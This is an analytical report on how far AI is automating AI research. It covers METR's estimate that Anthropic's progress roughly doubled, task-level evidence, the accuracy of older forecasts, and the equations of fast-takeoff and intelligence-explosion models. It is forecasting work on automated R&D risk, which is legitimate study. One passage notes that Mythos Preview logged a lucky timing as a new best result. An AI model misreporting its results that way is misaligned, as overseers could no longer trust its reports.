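METR assessed the pace of progress at Anthropic rather than individual tasks. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

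METR's estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled applies only to well-specified tasks. The main evidence for it is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends on the method. Alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably overstates the acceleration. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own scores are the better guide.

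An index can show that progress sped up, but not what caused it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. METR estimated, much more tentatively, that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and thought other factors played a larger role in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

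METR's central figures imply that AI alone sped up progress about 1.7 times. As a rough check, even if the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads had taken people no time, staff would have worked only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If both figures are right, much of AI's contribution must come from work that people still lead, or from better experiments rather than saved hours.

Outsiders can't test this explanation properly. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". The public can examine the reasoning about the index, but must rely on METR's judgement for much of the case that AI was the cause. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Anthropic's chief executive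 called for a slowdown during the assessment. Evidence of fast progress could please investors and alarm regulators, so it isn't clear which conclusion would have suited the company.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But in light of the assessment, it thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

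### The 2024 ratings against the record

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds evidence about individual tasks, mostly from the first half of 2026. The table compares this evidence and OpenAI's with the ratings Owen derived from his eight interviews.

| Research task | 2024 rating | Evidence from 2026 | Did the predicted order hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Harder to automate | Agents at OpenAI do very little of it, and people at Anthropic still choose the problems | Yes |
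| Detailed planning | Unclear | Agents designed every experiment in one Anthropic project | No firm prediction, but ahead of high-level planning |
| Prototype engineering | Easier | Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic was adopting in May | Yes |
| Performance engineering | Unclear | Claude made a small training program 52 times faster, but OpenAI's agents usually fail at serving code | No firm prediction, and results vary widely |
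| Debugging | Easier | One OpenAI team stopped holding help sessions for researchers | Yes |
| Organising training across many machines | Unclear | Claude found a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of jobs | No firm prediction, and good evidence only for repairs |
| Monitoring training runs | Easier | OpenAI's agents succeed 79 per cent of the time without help | Yes |
| Analysing results | Harder | Agents can steer some investigations, but staff still criticise their judgement | Probably |

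AI has automated the three tasks that Owen rated easier much further than the two he rated harder. A random order would put the easier three first one time in ten (3! × 2!/5!). So the ratings did better than chance, but part of the order was easy to guess because researchers already used AI for coding in 2024.

The forecasts of timing were much less accurate. OpenAI's "research intern" can already do, though not reliably, roughly what Owen's two most optimistic interviewees expected agents to do by August 2029. One of the pessimists thought AI assistance would raise productivity by 50 per cent at most. If METR is right that AI has sped up overall progress by about 70 per cent, productivity must have risen by more than 70 per cent, because part of research is waiting for experiments.

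Performance engineering shows how much automation depends on a clear target. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Claude can try a change, time it and try again, much like the search that one professor described to Field and colleagues. A developer of serving code has many more things to get right, and a single timing can't measure them all.

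AI has debugged well even in large clusters, which one of Owen's interviewees thought would be hard because research papers rarely describe cluster faults. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade caused training jobs to crash, and an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would have needed two to three days. The lack of published descriptions mattered less than expected because an agent with access to a cluster can find a fault by experimenting, without knowing about it in advance.

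In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Claude wrote four-fifths of the code in May but led only about a quarter of research and development in August, so the share of code it writes is a poor guide to how much of the other work it does. More code also means more to review. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public website.

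### Choosing experiments and interpreting results

The best evidence that AI can do ideation comes from a project that Anthropic published in April 2026. Claude-powered agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another. Anthropic measured success as the share of a gap that they closed:

share = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

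The gap is the difference between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If these scores were 60 and 80, a method that scored 70 would close half of the gap. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the actual gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97 per cent.

The agents used 800 hours in total, while two people working a normal week have about 80. The comparison therefore shows what a lab can buy with the project's $18,000 of compute, rather than who has better ideas per hour. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the agents always had feedback on whether an idea had worked. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, a problem Forethought's interviewees had raised about small experiments.

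Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement on 129 real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the human or the model had made the better choice. Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 64 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 55 to 72 per cent for Mythos Preview.

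These numbers don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic doesn't claim they do. Suppose that at each of these moments there were two equally attractive directions, one good and one bad. The researcher had by definition taken the bad one, so a model choosing at random would beat the researcher half the time. Opus 4.5 did no better than that. The improvement between the two models is more meaningful because both faced the same moments, though the judge may rate suggestions higher when they resemble its own.

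Records of where successful ideas came from would be better evidence. OpenAI's November report contains a little evidence of this kind, according to The Rundown AI. Interviewed staff complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from the work on GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's flagship models. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about the initial training of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. These are a few people's recollections, and "helped" could mean anything from having the idea to running the experiment that suggested it.

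Anthropic argues that AI may not need great ideas, because most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This describes much of the daily work well. But Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gains they could account for to two changes. If that is typical, an AI that makes all the routine improvements but misses the rare large ones could miss most of the long-run gains.

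The evidence on interpreting results is weaker still. Investigating why a model did badly on a benchmark requires interpreting results at every step, so the test with the detours covers some of this skill. But Mythos Preview had recorded a lucky timing as a new best result, and Anthropic says people are still better at knowing which results to trust. Companies can count finished tasks and lines of code automatically, but they can identify a wrong conclusion only if somebody later finds out the truth.

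### The milestones of the 2023 questionnaire

AI Impacts' respondents gave dates for three research tasks and two mathematical ones, and AI's progress can now be compared with those dates. Each date is the year in which the combined forecast reached a 50 per cent chance.

| Milestone | Expected | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a language model from a one-sentence request | By 2028 | Almost certainly met |
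| Replicate a machine learning study | 2035 | Probably met |
| Answer a given question with a paper fit for a leading conference | 2042 | Possibly met |
| Think of and prove theorems worthy of a top journal | 2045 | Met for the proofs, less clear for thinking of the theorems |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2050 | Met |

Agents that can run a project on supervising a stronger model can presumably also fine-tune a model to improve a benchmark score. For replication, the main evidence is CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and tests whether it can reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. Replicating a study without the original code would be harder, but the milestone requires only that a well-resourced lab could get AI to do it within a year, and that has probably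 been met.

Whether AI had reached the conference-paper milestone is harder to judge. The AI Scientist's manuscript passed review, but at a workshop with a much lower standard. Anthropic's agents started from a given question, as the milestone requires, and achieved a strikingly strong score, but they didn't produce a finished paper. In October 2026, Owen and Bye still considered end-to-end research an obvious gap. Even if AI needs several more years to meet the standard, the forecast of 2042 looks much too late.

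There is little doubt that AI can prove major results in mathematics. In October 2026, after its solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on fluid flow, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that the proof has a version for a computer proof checker, and that a specialist who had worked on the conjecture for years said it invents a completely new construction. The 2023 respondents had expected such results to come 24 years later than they did.

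The forecast was clearly far off, although an event can happen before its 50 per cent date by chance. Someone whose forecast reached 50 per cent after 27 years, and had the same shape as the invented respondent's in the section on questionnaires, would have given a famous problem only about a 1.5 per cent chance of being solved within three years. The average of many people's forecasts would be somewhat higher, because some expected rapid progress.

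The respondents also got the order wrong. They expected AI to write a good machine learning paper before it proved important theorems, and to solve a famous problem last. Instead, AI solved famous problems while it was still unclear whether it could write a good machine learning paper. Novelty, which some of Owen's interviewees suggested was the obstacle, can't fully explain this, because a proof with a new construction is novel. But a proof has a definite standard of correctness, and people had chosen the problems long before. Testing an idea for training a better model may require an expensive experiment, and the result may be ambiguous.

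Checking mathematics without a computer is still a lot of work. The Rundown AI reports that the day after OpenAI's October release, the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error undermined an argument, and revised fourteen others. AI research has no equivalent of a proof checker for finding such mistakes in the interpretation of an experiment.

### Were the forecasts mostly too slow?

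Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored AI Impacts' 2016 survey about six years later, soon after ChatGPT appeared. It judged the survey's forecasts, which included 32 specific milestones, "just right" overall. Some tasks had taken longer than expected, and AI still could not fold laundry or master the video game Angry Birds.

Forecasts for the end of 2025 were also fairly good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results on five benchmarks. Forecasters were about right on RE-Bench, a set of day-long machine learning tasks, and on FrontierMath, where they predicted 40 per cent and AI scored 40.7. They were fairly close on a test of software engineering. The two clearest errors were both underestimates, though neither was enormous. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, forecasters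 predicted 60 per cent and AI scored 72.6, which Epoch had first recorded as 66.3. On Cybench, a set of hacking problems, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

Forecasting errors grew in 2026. Todd's October 2026 review of 18 months of forecasts found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies came closest and were slightly too optimistic. Discounting their predictions would have made a forecast worse over this period, although there is good reason to do so because they profit from optimism. Their accuracy so far doesn't show that they will be right about the next step, because the same optimism would have led them to make the same predictions if progress had been slower.

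Forecasters mostly expected AI to progress more slowly at AI research than it did, and their errors were largest on tasks where a computer or an expert can check the answer. The exceptions are the people who expected AI to do better on RE-Bench in 2025 than it did, who were right about the direction but expected the progress too soon. Nobody can score forecasts of ideation in the same way, because the 2023 questionnaire didn't cover when AI would choose a research question worth answering.

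## How fast-takeoff models represent the automation of research

A fast-takeoff model needs estimates of how soon AI will take over ideation, how much faster research will go once AI writes all the code, and how quickly good ideas run out. In four models published between 2023 and 2025, a few of these estimates came from small surveys of researchers, and many more came from past trends or the modellers' own judgement.

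### Tasks in order of difficulty

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate nearly all of them. He weighted the tasks by their economic value in 2020, so the model covers the whole economy, of which AI research is only one part.

The model ranks tasks by how much effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do them. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a summary of the report, Davidson's best guess is that the last task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first 20 per cent of tasks, and he interpolates the requirements for the tasks in between. If those tasks were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in effective compute would automate another 20 per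 cent of all tasks.

Davidson estimated the gap from rough comparisons, not from a poll of researchers. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes some of them. The brains of more and less intelligent people differ in size by much less than a factor of ten, which suggests a small gap. But GPT-4 took about a hundred times the effective compute of GPT-3, and the improvement seems smaller than the step from doing a fifth of human jobs to doing them all, which suggests a larger one. Davidson's estimates range from a factor of ten to a factor of a billion. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, AI would cross the gap in one year at the low end, four at the best guess and nine at the high end.

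The growth rate would not stay constant, because AI would also speed up work on chips and algorithms. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute, given the share of tasks that AI can do. They belong to the same family as the formula with a ceiling that Davidson later used for Forethought. A simplified version for tasks is

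output = (average of *x*^*ρ* over all tasks)^(1/*ρ*)

where *x* is the amount of work that goes into a task and *ρ* describes how well one task can make up for another. Suppose AI does half of the tasks in unlimited quantity, and people move to the other half, so that each of those gets twice as much work as before. With *ρ* = −1, output rises fourfold: (½ × 2^−1)^−1 = 4. If no task could make up for another, output would only double.

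Later models concentrate on what happens after AI has automated all research, which Davidson did not design his main model to predict. With his original settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and with newer data the model predicts it in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### The AI 2027 forecast

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) made the calculation that supports the most dramatic part of the *AI 2027* scenario. They assumed that an AI able to do all the coding in AI research arrives in March 2027 and that training compute stays fixed from then on, so all further progress comes from better software. They then defined four milestones.

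| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up of software progress | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding of the best human coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15 per cent chance of no time at all | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
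| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the median and the best | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Far outperform the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

By definition, the first three also finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best person, and the company can run 30 times as many of them as it has human researchers.

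To get a date, the model divides the time that people would need by the speed-up, which grows along the way. If people would need *H* years and the speed-up rises exponentially from *m*₁ to *m*₂ as the work advances, the calendar time is

*H* × (1/*m*₁ − 1/*m*₂) / ln(*m*₂/*m*₁)

Going from the superhuman to the superintelligent researcher, which would take human researchers 19 years, would take 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10, or about 0.3 years, at the AI-accelerated pace.

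The estimates of how long people would need are extremely uncertain. The 80 per cent interval runs from 2.3 to 380 years for the 19-year estimate, and from 2.4 years to a million for the 95-year estimate. The 19-year estimate comes from a calculation about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that the field would have done about ten years' worth of research, at the 2025 rate, by the time AI matched a median researcher at a leading company, and that people would need five more years to reach the level of the best, which would increase the total stock of research by a factor of 1.5. The next milestone is twice as far away, so the stock has to grow by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25, from 15 years' worth to about 34, which would take people about 19 years. If they needed ten years for the first step instead of five, they would need 60 for the second.

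### Where the speed-ups come from

The superhuman coder makes coding about a hundred times as fast, but Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that overall software progress would be only five times as fast. Their largest factor, between 1.5 and 3, comes from concentrating chips on the best project. A team with 20 per cent of a company's chips would not go five times as fast if it had all of them, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. If coding were instant, the team would go nearly five times as fast. Running smaller experiments contributes a factor of 1.2 to 2, and wasting less compute on bugs and on runs that should have been stopped contributes another 1.2 to 2. Experiments that test more things at once contribute 1.1 to 1.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland then cut the estimate by up to a fifth because copies of one AI may share blind spots. The product is 5.8, which they lowered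 to 5. These factors are all guesses, though Forethought had asked its interviewees about several of the same gains.

The same approach gave a 417-fold speed-up for the superhuman researcher. The forecasters thought this was too high and relied more on four small surveys.

| Who answered | Question | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 185 people in a Twitter poll | How much faster would your research go with ten times the compute? | 1.2 to 2 times as fast |
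| 6 AI safety researchers in a Slack poll | The same question, and how much slower with a tenth of the compute? | 1.18 times as fast, and 0.6 times |
| 8 friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind | How much faster would research go if all your colleagues were as good as the best, compared with all being as good as the median? | 6.25 times as fast, or 3.25 counting only research taste |
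| 5 current or former frontier-lab staff | Forethought's scenario of 30 copies at 30 times the speed | About 5 times as fast |

One method starts with researchers who work 30 times as fast on the same chips, which leaves each with a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thinking. In the Slack poll, the answer for a tenth of the compute was 0.6 of full speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 0.4 because frontier research depends more on compute than the respondents' work did. Extrapolating to a thirtieth of the compute, they got 22 per cent of full speed, so people who think 30 times as fast make progress about 7 times as fast. Their formula, 0.4^(log 30 / log 10), actually gives 26 per cent, or a speed-up of nearly 8 times. The choice of 0.4 matters more than this error, since the poll's 0.6 would have given a speed-up of 14 times.

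They multiplied the 7 by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers, a figure they reached by brainstorming. They then multiplied by 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best. This factor is the square root of the eight friends' median answer, because real teams already include some excellent people. Finally, they roughly halved the result for loss of diversity, an adjustment they called a wild guess, and got 26.

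The other method starts from the answers to Forethought's scenario, which average about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because the interviewees had estimated AI progress as a whole, about half of which comes from extra training compute. They then multiplied by the same 2.5 for skill and got 24. They were surprised that the two methods agreed, and settled on 25. The shared factor doesn't affect how closely the methods agree, but if the eight friends were wrong about their best colleagues, both results would be wrong by the same proportion.

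The 250-fold speed-up also came from the friends' answers. By their estimate, a company whose researchers were all as good at choosing experiments as its best one would progress 3.25 times as fast as a company of median researchers. The superintelligent researcher is two such steps above the best person, and 3.25² is roughly 10, so its speed-up is 10 times 25, or 250. For superintelligence, they guessed another factor of 8 after allowing for diminishing returns.

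The forecasters sometimes adjusted survey answers before using them. An optional question asked how much AI assistance was already speeding up algorithmic progress. The answers, mostly from November 2024, had a median of 1.2, while the scenario's website gave a factor of 1.05 for December 2024. Lifland explained that the two figures used different baselines, and that respondents tend to confuse faster labour with faster progress. At least two respondents seemed not to have understood the difference. The correction may well be right, but the forecasters based it on their own judgement, not on a rule fixed in advance.

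### Coding, taste and compute in one equation

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the AI 2027 calculation. Its first stage ends with an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. In the second stage, AI comes to match the best human researcher's research taste, and in the third it improves itself without needing people. Its milestones are easier to reach than AI 2027's because the AI no longer has to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous.

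The main equation describes how quickly software improves:

growth rate of *S* = *T* × *X* / *S*^*β*

*S* is software efficiency, or how much capability developers get from a given amount of training compute. *T* is the average research taste of whoever chooses the experiments, *X* is experiment throughput, and *β* describes how much harder new improvements become to find as *S* rises. All the quantities are relative to their starting values. Throughput depends on compute for experiments, *C*, and on coding labour, *L*:

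*X* = (*α* × *C*^(0.65*ρ*) + (1 − *α*) × *L*^(0.5*ρ*))^(1/*ρ*)

Here *α* sets the relative weight of compute and labour, and *ρ*, with a median estimate of −0.155, describes how well one can replace the other. The powers 0.65 and 0.5 represent diminishing returns. With a power of 0.5, four times as many coders count as only twice as much coding labour.

Coding labour combines many tasks, using the same kind of formula as Davidson's but with *ρ* = −2, so the tasks that still need people limit the gains from automating the others more severely. If AI again does half of the tasks in unlimited quantity and people move to the rest, coding labour rises by a factor of 2.8. Diminishing returns reduce this to an effective 1.7, and with *α* = ½ (chosen for this example) throughput rises by only 29 per cent.

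Multiplying *S* by training compute gives effective compute. As effective compute grows, it feeds back into research by letting AI do more coding tasks and by improving AI's research taste. The company's average taste rises slowly at first, as AI replaces the weakest judges of experiments, and faster once everybody relies on AI.

Whether this feedback becomes explosive depends mainly on how fast taste improves compared with how fast research gets harder. Let *m* be the number of doublings of taste for each doubling of effective compute. Lifland's median values imply *m* = 0.248 and *β* = 0.315. When software efficiency doubles, taste improves by a factor of 2^0.248 = 1.19, but research becomes 2^0.315 = 1.24 times as hard, so progress slows to about 95 per cent of its earlier rate. If the company has also doubled its compute for experiments, throughput rises by 25 per cent (again with *α*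 = ½), and progress speeds up by 19 per cent instead.

AI Futures Project calls it a "taste-only singularity" if better taste by itself makes each doubling of AI's contribution quicker than the last. The ratio of one doubling time to the one before is

2^(*β*/*m* − 1)

which is 1.2 for the median values. Each doubling takes 20 per cent longer, so taste alone would not cause an explosion. In the AI 2027 model each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. But the parameters are so uncertain that successive doublings get faster in 38 per cent of the new model's simulations.

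The model's estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves is based on how fast AI passed through the human range on other measures. A separate parameter sets how much taste varies among people, and it originally put the top researcher in a thousand at 3.7 times the median. Twelve survey responses were roughly consistent with the assumed shape of that distribution, but they concerned only people. The model extends the curve to AI systems with far better taste than any person, and nobody has experience with such systems.

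With median settings, the new model also moved the arrival of AI 2027's superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to a lower estimate of how much AI assistance speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The older model had ignored diminishing returns to software research and miscalculated intermediate speed-ups.

Time horizons originally determined when the automated coder was predicted to arrive, which made the date sensitive to assumptions about them. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and that changing just one, which governs how time horizons grow, can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The paper's simpler model has eight parameters and still predicts more than 99 per cent automation of AI research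 in late 2032. Most of its simulations give 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, even without full automation of coding or superhuman research taste.

### Staff polls as a trend line

By spring 2026, AI progress had led the forecasters to move their dates earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made a larger revision. It still uses time horizons to date the automated coder, along with AI companies' revenue, but gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

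A simple version assumes that the gain (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value, the rise would take 44 months.

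The growth rate comes partly from Anthropic's polls of its own staff. In September 2025, heavy users of Claude Code reported a median uplift of 1.25 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and seven months later the geometric mean for Mythos Preview was 4. The gain (uplift minus one) therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. AI Futures Project lengthened this to three and a half months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

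AI Futures Project accepts that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this matters little for the trend unless the bias has grown. That is true if staff exaggerate the gain by a constant factor. But if they exaggerate their total speed by a constant factor of 1.2, the true uplifts are 1.04 and 3.3, and the gain doubled every five or six weeks. In that case, a steady bias would have made the trend look slower than it was. Comparing a median from one poll with a mean from another also adds noise.

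All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The same few people chose the parameters for each method, though. They tried not to look at the results while doing so, but acknowledge they may still have been biased towards their existing views.

The revision also changed what happens afterwards. A forthcoming evaluation of research taste by P-Zero Research suggested that AI's taste was improving faster than Lifland had assumed. In preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts on verifiable research judgements. Lifland raised the rate of improvement from 2.1 to 2.3 and the gap between median and top researchers from 3.7 to 4, which together raise *m* by about 16 per cent. *m* would have to rise by 27 per cent to exceed the original model's *β*, and Kokotajlo's own rate of improvement, 3, would be enough. But the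 builders also made the fastest takeoffs less likely by including the time it takes to train a new model before a better algorithm becomes useful.

### Davidson and Houlden's three quantities

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts from the point at which AI has automated all AI research. Its model has fewer parts than the AI Futures Model. The results depend mainly on how much software progress speeds up initially, how the returns to research change after that, and how far software can improve before it reaches physical limits.

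The returns parameter, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Better software provides more AI labour, so with compute fixed each doubling of efficiency takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. Above *r* = 1 progress accelerates, and below it progress slows. Take an invented case in which software efficiency normally doubles every eight months and full automation makes progress eight times as fast. The first doubling takes one month. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, then take about six months if *r* is 1.2, ten months if it is 1, and 25 months if it is 0.8. People would have needed 80 months, so even the slowest case is a large acceleration, though only the first one keeps getting faster.

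Kokotajlo and Lifland reported in April 2025 that Davidson's latest estimate of *r* was 1.2, down from 2 in 2022, while their median was 4. Both estimates start from measurements of efficiency, such as how much less compute newer algorithms need to match an old model. These measurements miss improvements that let AI do things older methods could not have done with any realistic amount of compute. Davidson doubled his estimate to allow for this, but Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the allowance should be much larger. A questionnaire would be unlikely to resolve this disagreement, because it is about how to measure progress as well as how much there has been.

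Davidson explained in a comment on the paper that he had estimated the limits by interviewing various people about how AI could become more efficient than the human brain and how large the gains might be, then having others review the results. He called these estimates especially speculative and agreed that the range should probably have been much wider. Modellers assume vastly different limits. Epoch AI's GATE, an economic model that builds on Davidson's 2023 work, by default caps software efficiency at 10,000 times today's level, which is about 13 doublings. Davidson's earlier model allows a trillionfold improvement, or about 40 doublings.

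### What researchers could be asked

Researchers could comment on many of the numbers in these models from their own work. The table turns the main assumptions into questions.

| Model | Questions for AI researchers |
|---|---|
| Compute-centric model, 2023 | How much better would AI have to become to do your hardest task, once it can do the easiest fifth? If AI did everything else, how much would that task hold you back? |
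| AI 2027 forecast, April 2025 | How much sooner would you get results if coding took no time? Without AI's help, how long would people need to turn an AI that codes perfectly into one that does the whole job? |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 and 2026 | How much faster do you code with AI today? How much more do your best colleagues learn from an experiment than typical ones? How much would you slow down with a tenth of the compute? |
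| Davidson and Houlden's model, 2025 | If AI took over all research tomorrow, how much faster would software improve at first? How much more effort does it take to double efficiency now than it did five years ago? |

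## Where researchers' answers match the models and where they do not

Nobody has asked a large group of researchers about everything the models cover, but the interviews, questionnaires and staff polls cover many of the same topics. Researchers and modellers agree that AI will automate coding before it can choose good experiments. They disagree about when AI will reach each stage, how long it will take to get from the first to the second, and how much faster research will go in between.

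### From coding to research taste

All eight of Owen's interviewees expected AI to take over implementation first, and 17 of the 25 researchers who spoke to Field and colleagues described a path that starts with coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide research into implementing experiments and selecting them. They expect AI to master implementation first because code provides plenty of training data and is easier to check. In their central case, elite human scientists still direct the research after AI has taken over all the coding. Since AI was already better at coding than at planning by 2024, this agreement is little evidence that either group can predict what comes next.

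It is harder to predict whether research taste will improve alongside coding or lag behind it. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15 per cent chance that the first AI to master coding will already match the best researchers at everything else, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard to automate. They give a 55 per cent chance that AI will need only new training tasks to do so, such as predicting an experiment's result before it runs. The remaining 30 per cent is for a scientific obstacle, such as the need for a way to learn from much less data. Many of the sceptical interviewees expected a scientific obstacle.

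Their best argument is that good judgement is hard to train. One PhD student told Field and colleagues that often nobody can tell in advance which idea will change the field. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), Daniel Paleka adds that a lab would have to reward a model based on results that are rare and arrive long after the idea. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that the lack of an answer key could be a huge obstacle, but reply that coding has the same problem, since no simple test shows whether code is clean, secure and does what the scientist intended. They think that whatever method solves this for coding might need only a little adjustment for research. This is a good reply when the task is choosing a single experiment, which may produce a result within days, but it is less convincing for choosing a research direction, which may take years to prove worthwhile.

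Both sides may therefore be right about different parts of ideation. Owen's interviewees distinguished detailed planning from choosing a direction, and he rated only the second as clearly harder to automate. Thomas Kwa, who built METR's simpler model, treats early research taste as an extension of the planning that coding requires, and leaves out later research taste. AI Futures Project cites a preliminary finding that Claude Opus 5 matches human experts, but this also concerns only verifiable judgements. Brendan Halstead, one of the project's modellers, took the finding as a sign that human-level coding must be nearer too. His inference is reasonable if the two skills improve together, which the sceptics doubt.

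Even the scientific obstacle delays the AI 2027 model very little. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that people alone would need about five years to overcome it. With a speed-up that grows from 5 to 25 along the way, those five years shrink to six months:

5 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5 = 0.5 years

This assumes that fast coding helps as much with finding a missing idea as with other software research. If the search depended mostly on human insight and went only twice as fast, it would take two and a half years. For the whole step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, the combined estimate from four forecasts by FutureSearch, a forecasting company, was 0.55 years, compared with 0.3 in the model.

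The two sides also differ about how good taste can get. Kokotajlo and Lifland believe that an AI at the limits of intelligence would make progress at least 1,000 times as fast as the best people just by choosing better experiments. They see no sharp fall in returns among the best human researchers, and no reason to think people are near the limit. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose. Noise makes it hard to rank two similar ideas, but a better researcher could still think of a third that is far better than both. The objection therefore weakens the case for a factor of 1,000 but doesn't support any particular lower number.

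### How much automated coding speeds up research

By Amdahl's law, if AI does a share *a* of a project's working hours in no time, the project goes at most

1 / (1 − *a*)

times as fast. Two of Owen's interviewees described jobs of which coding agents could do at least half, and a third expected an agent to automate 60 per cent of the working day. These shares give speed-ups of 2 and 2.5. Both are upper limits, because agents take time and somebody has to check their work.

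Waiting for experiments lowers the limit further. Let *w* be the share of the project's calendar time during which everybody is waiting for a run to finish. AI can then remove only a share *a* of the remaining time, and the speed-up is

1 / (1 − *a*(1 − *w*))

| Share of time spent waiting | AI does 50 per cent of the work | AI does 60 per cent | AI does all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2.5 | No limit |
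| 20 per cent | 1.67 | 1.92 | 5 |
| 40 per cent | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.5 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that automating coding alone would make software progress 5 times as fast. By the formula, AI would have to remove four-fifths of the calendar time. In an invented project that is 40 per cent coding, 40 per cent waiting and 20 per cent thinking, instant coding would make the work only 1.67 times as fast. To reach 5, the waiting would have to disappear as well, leaving only the thinking.

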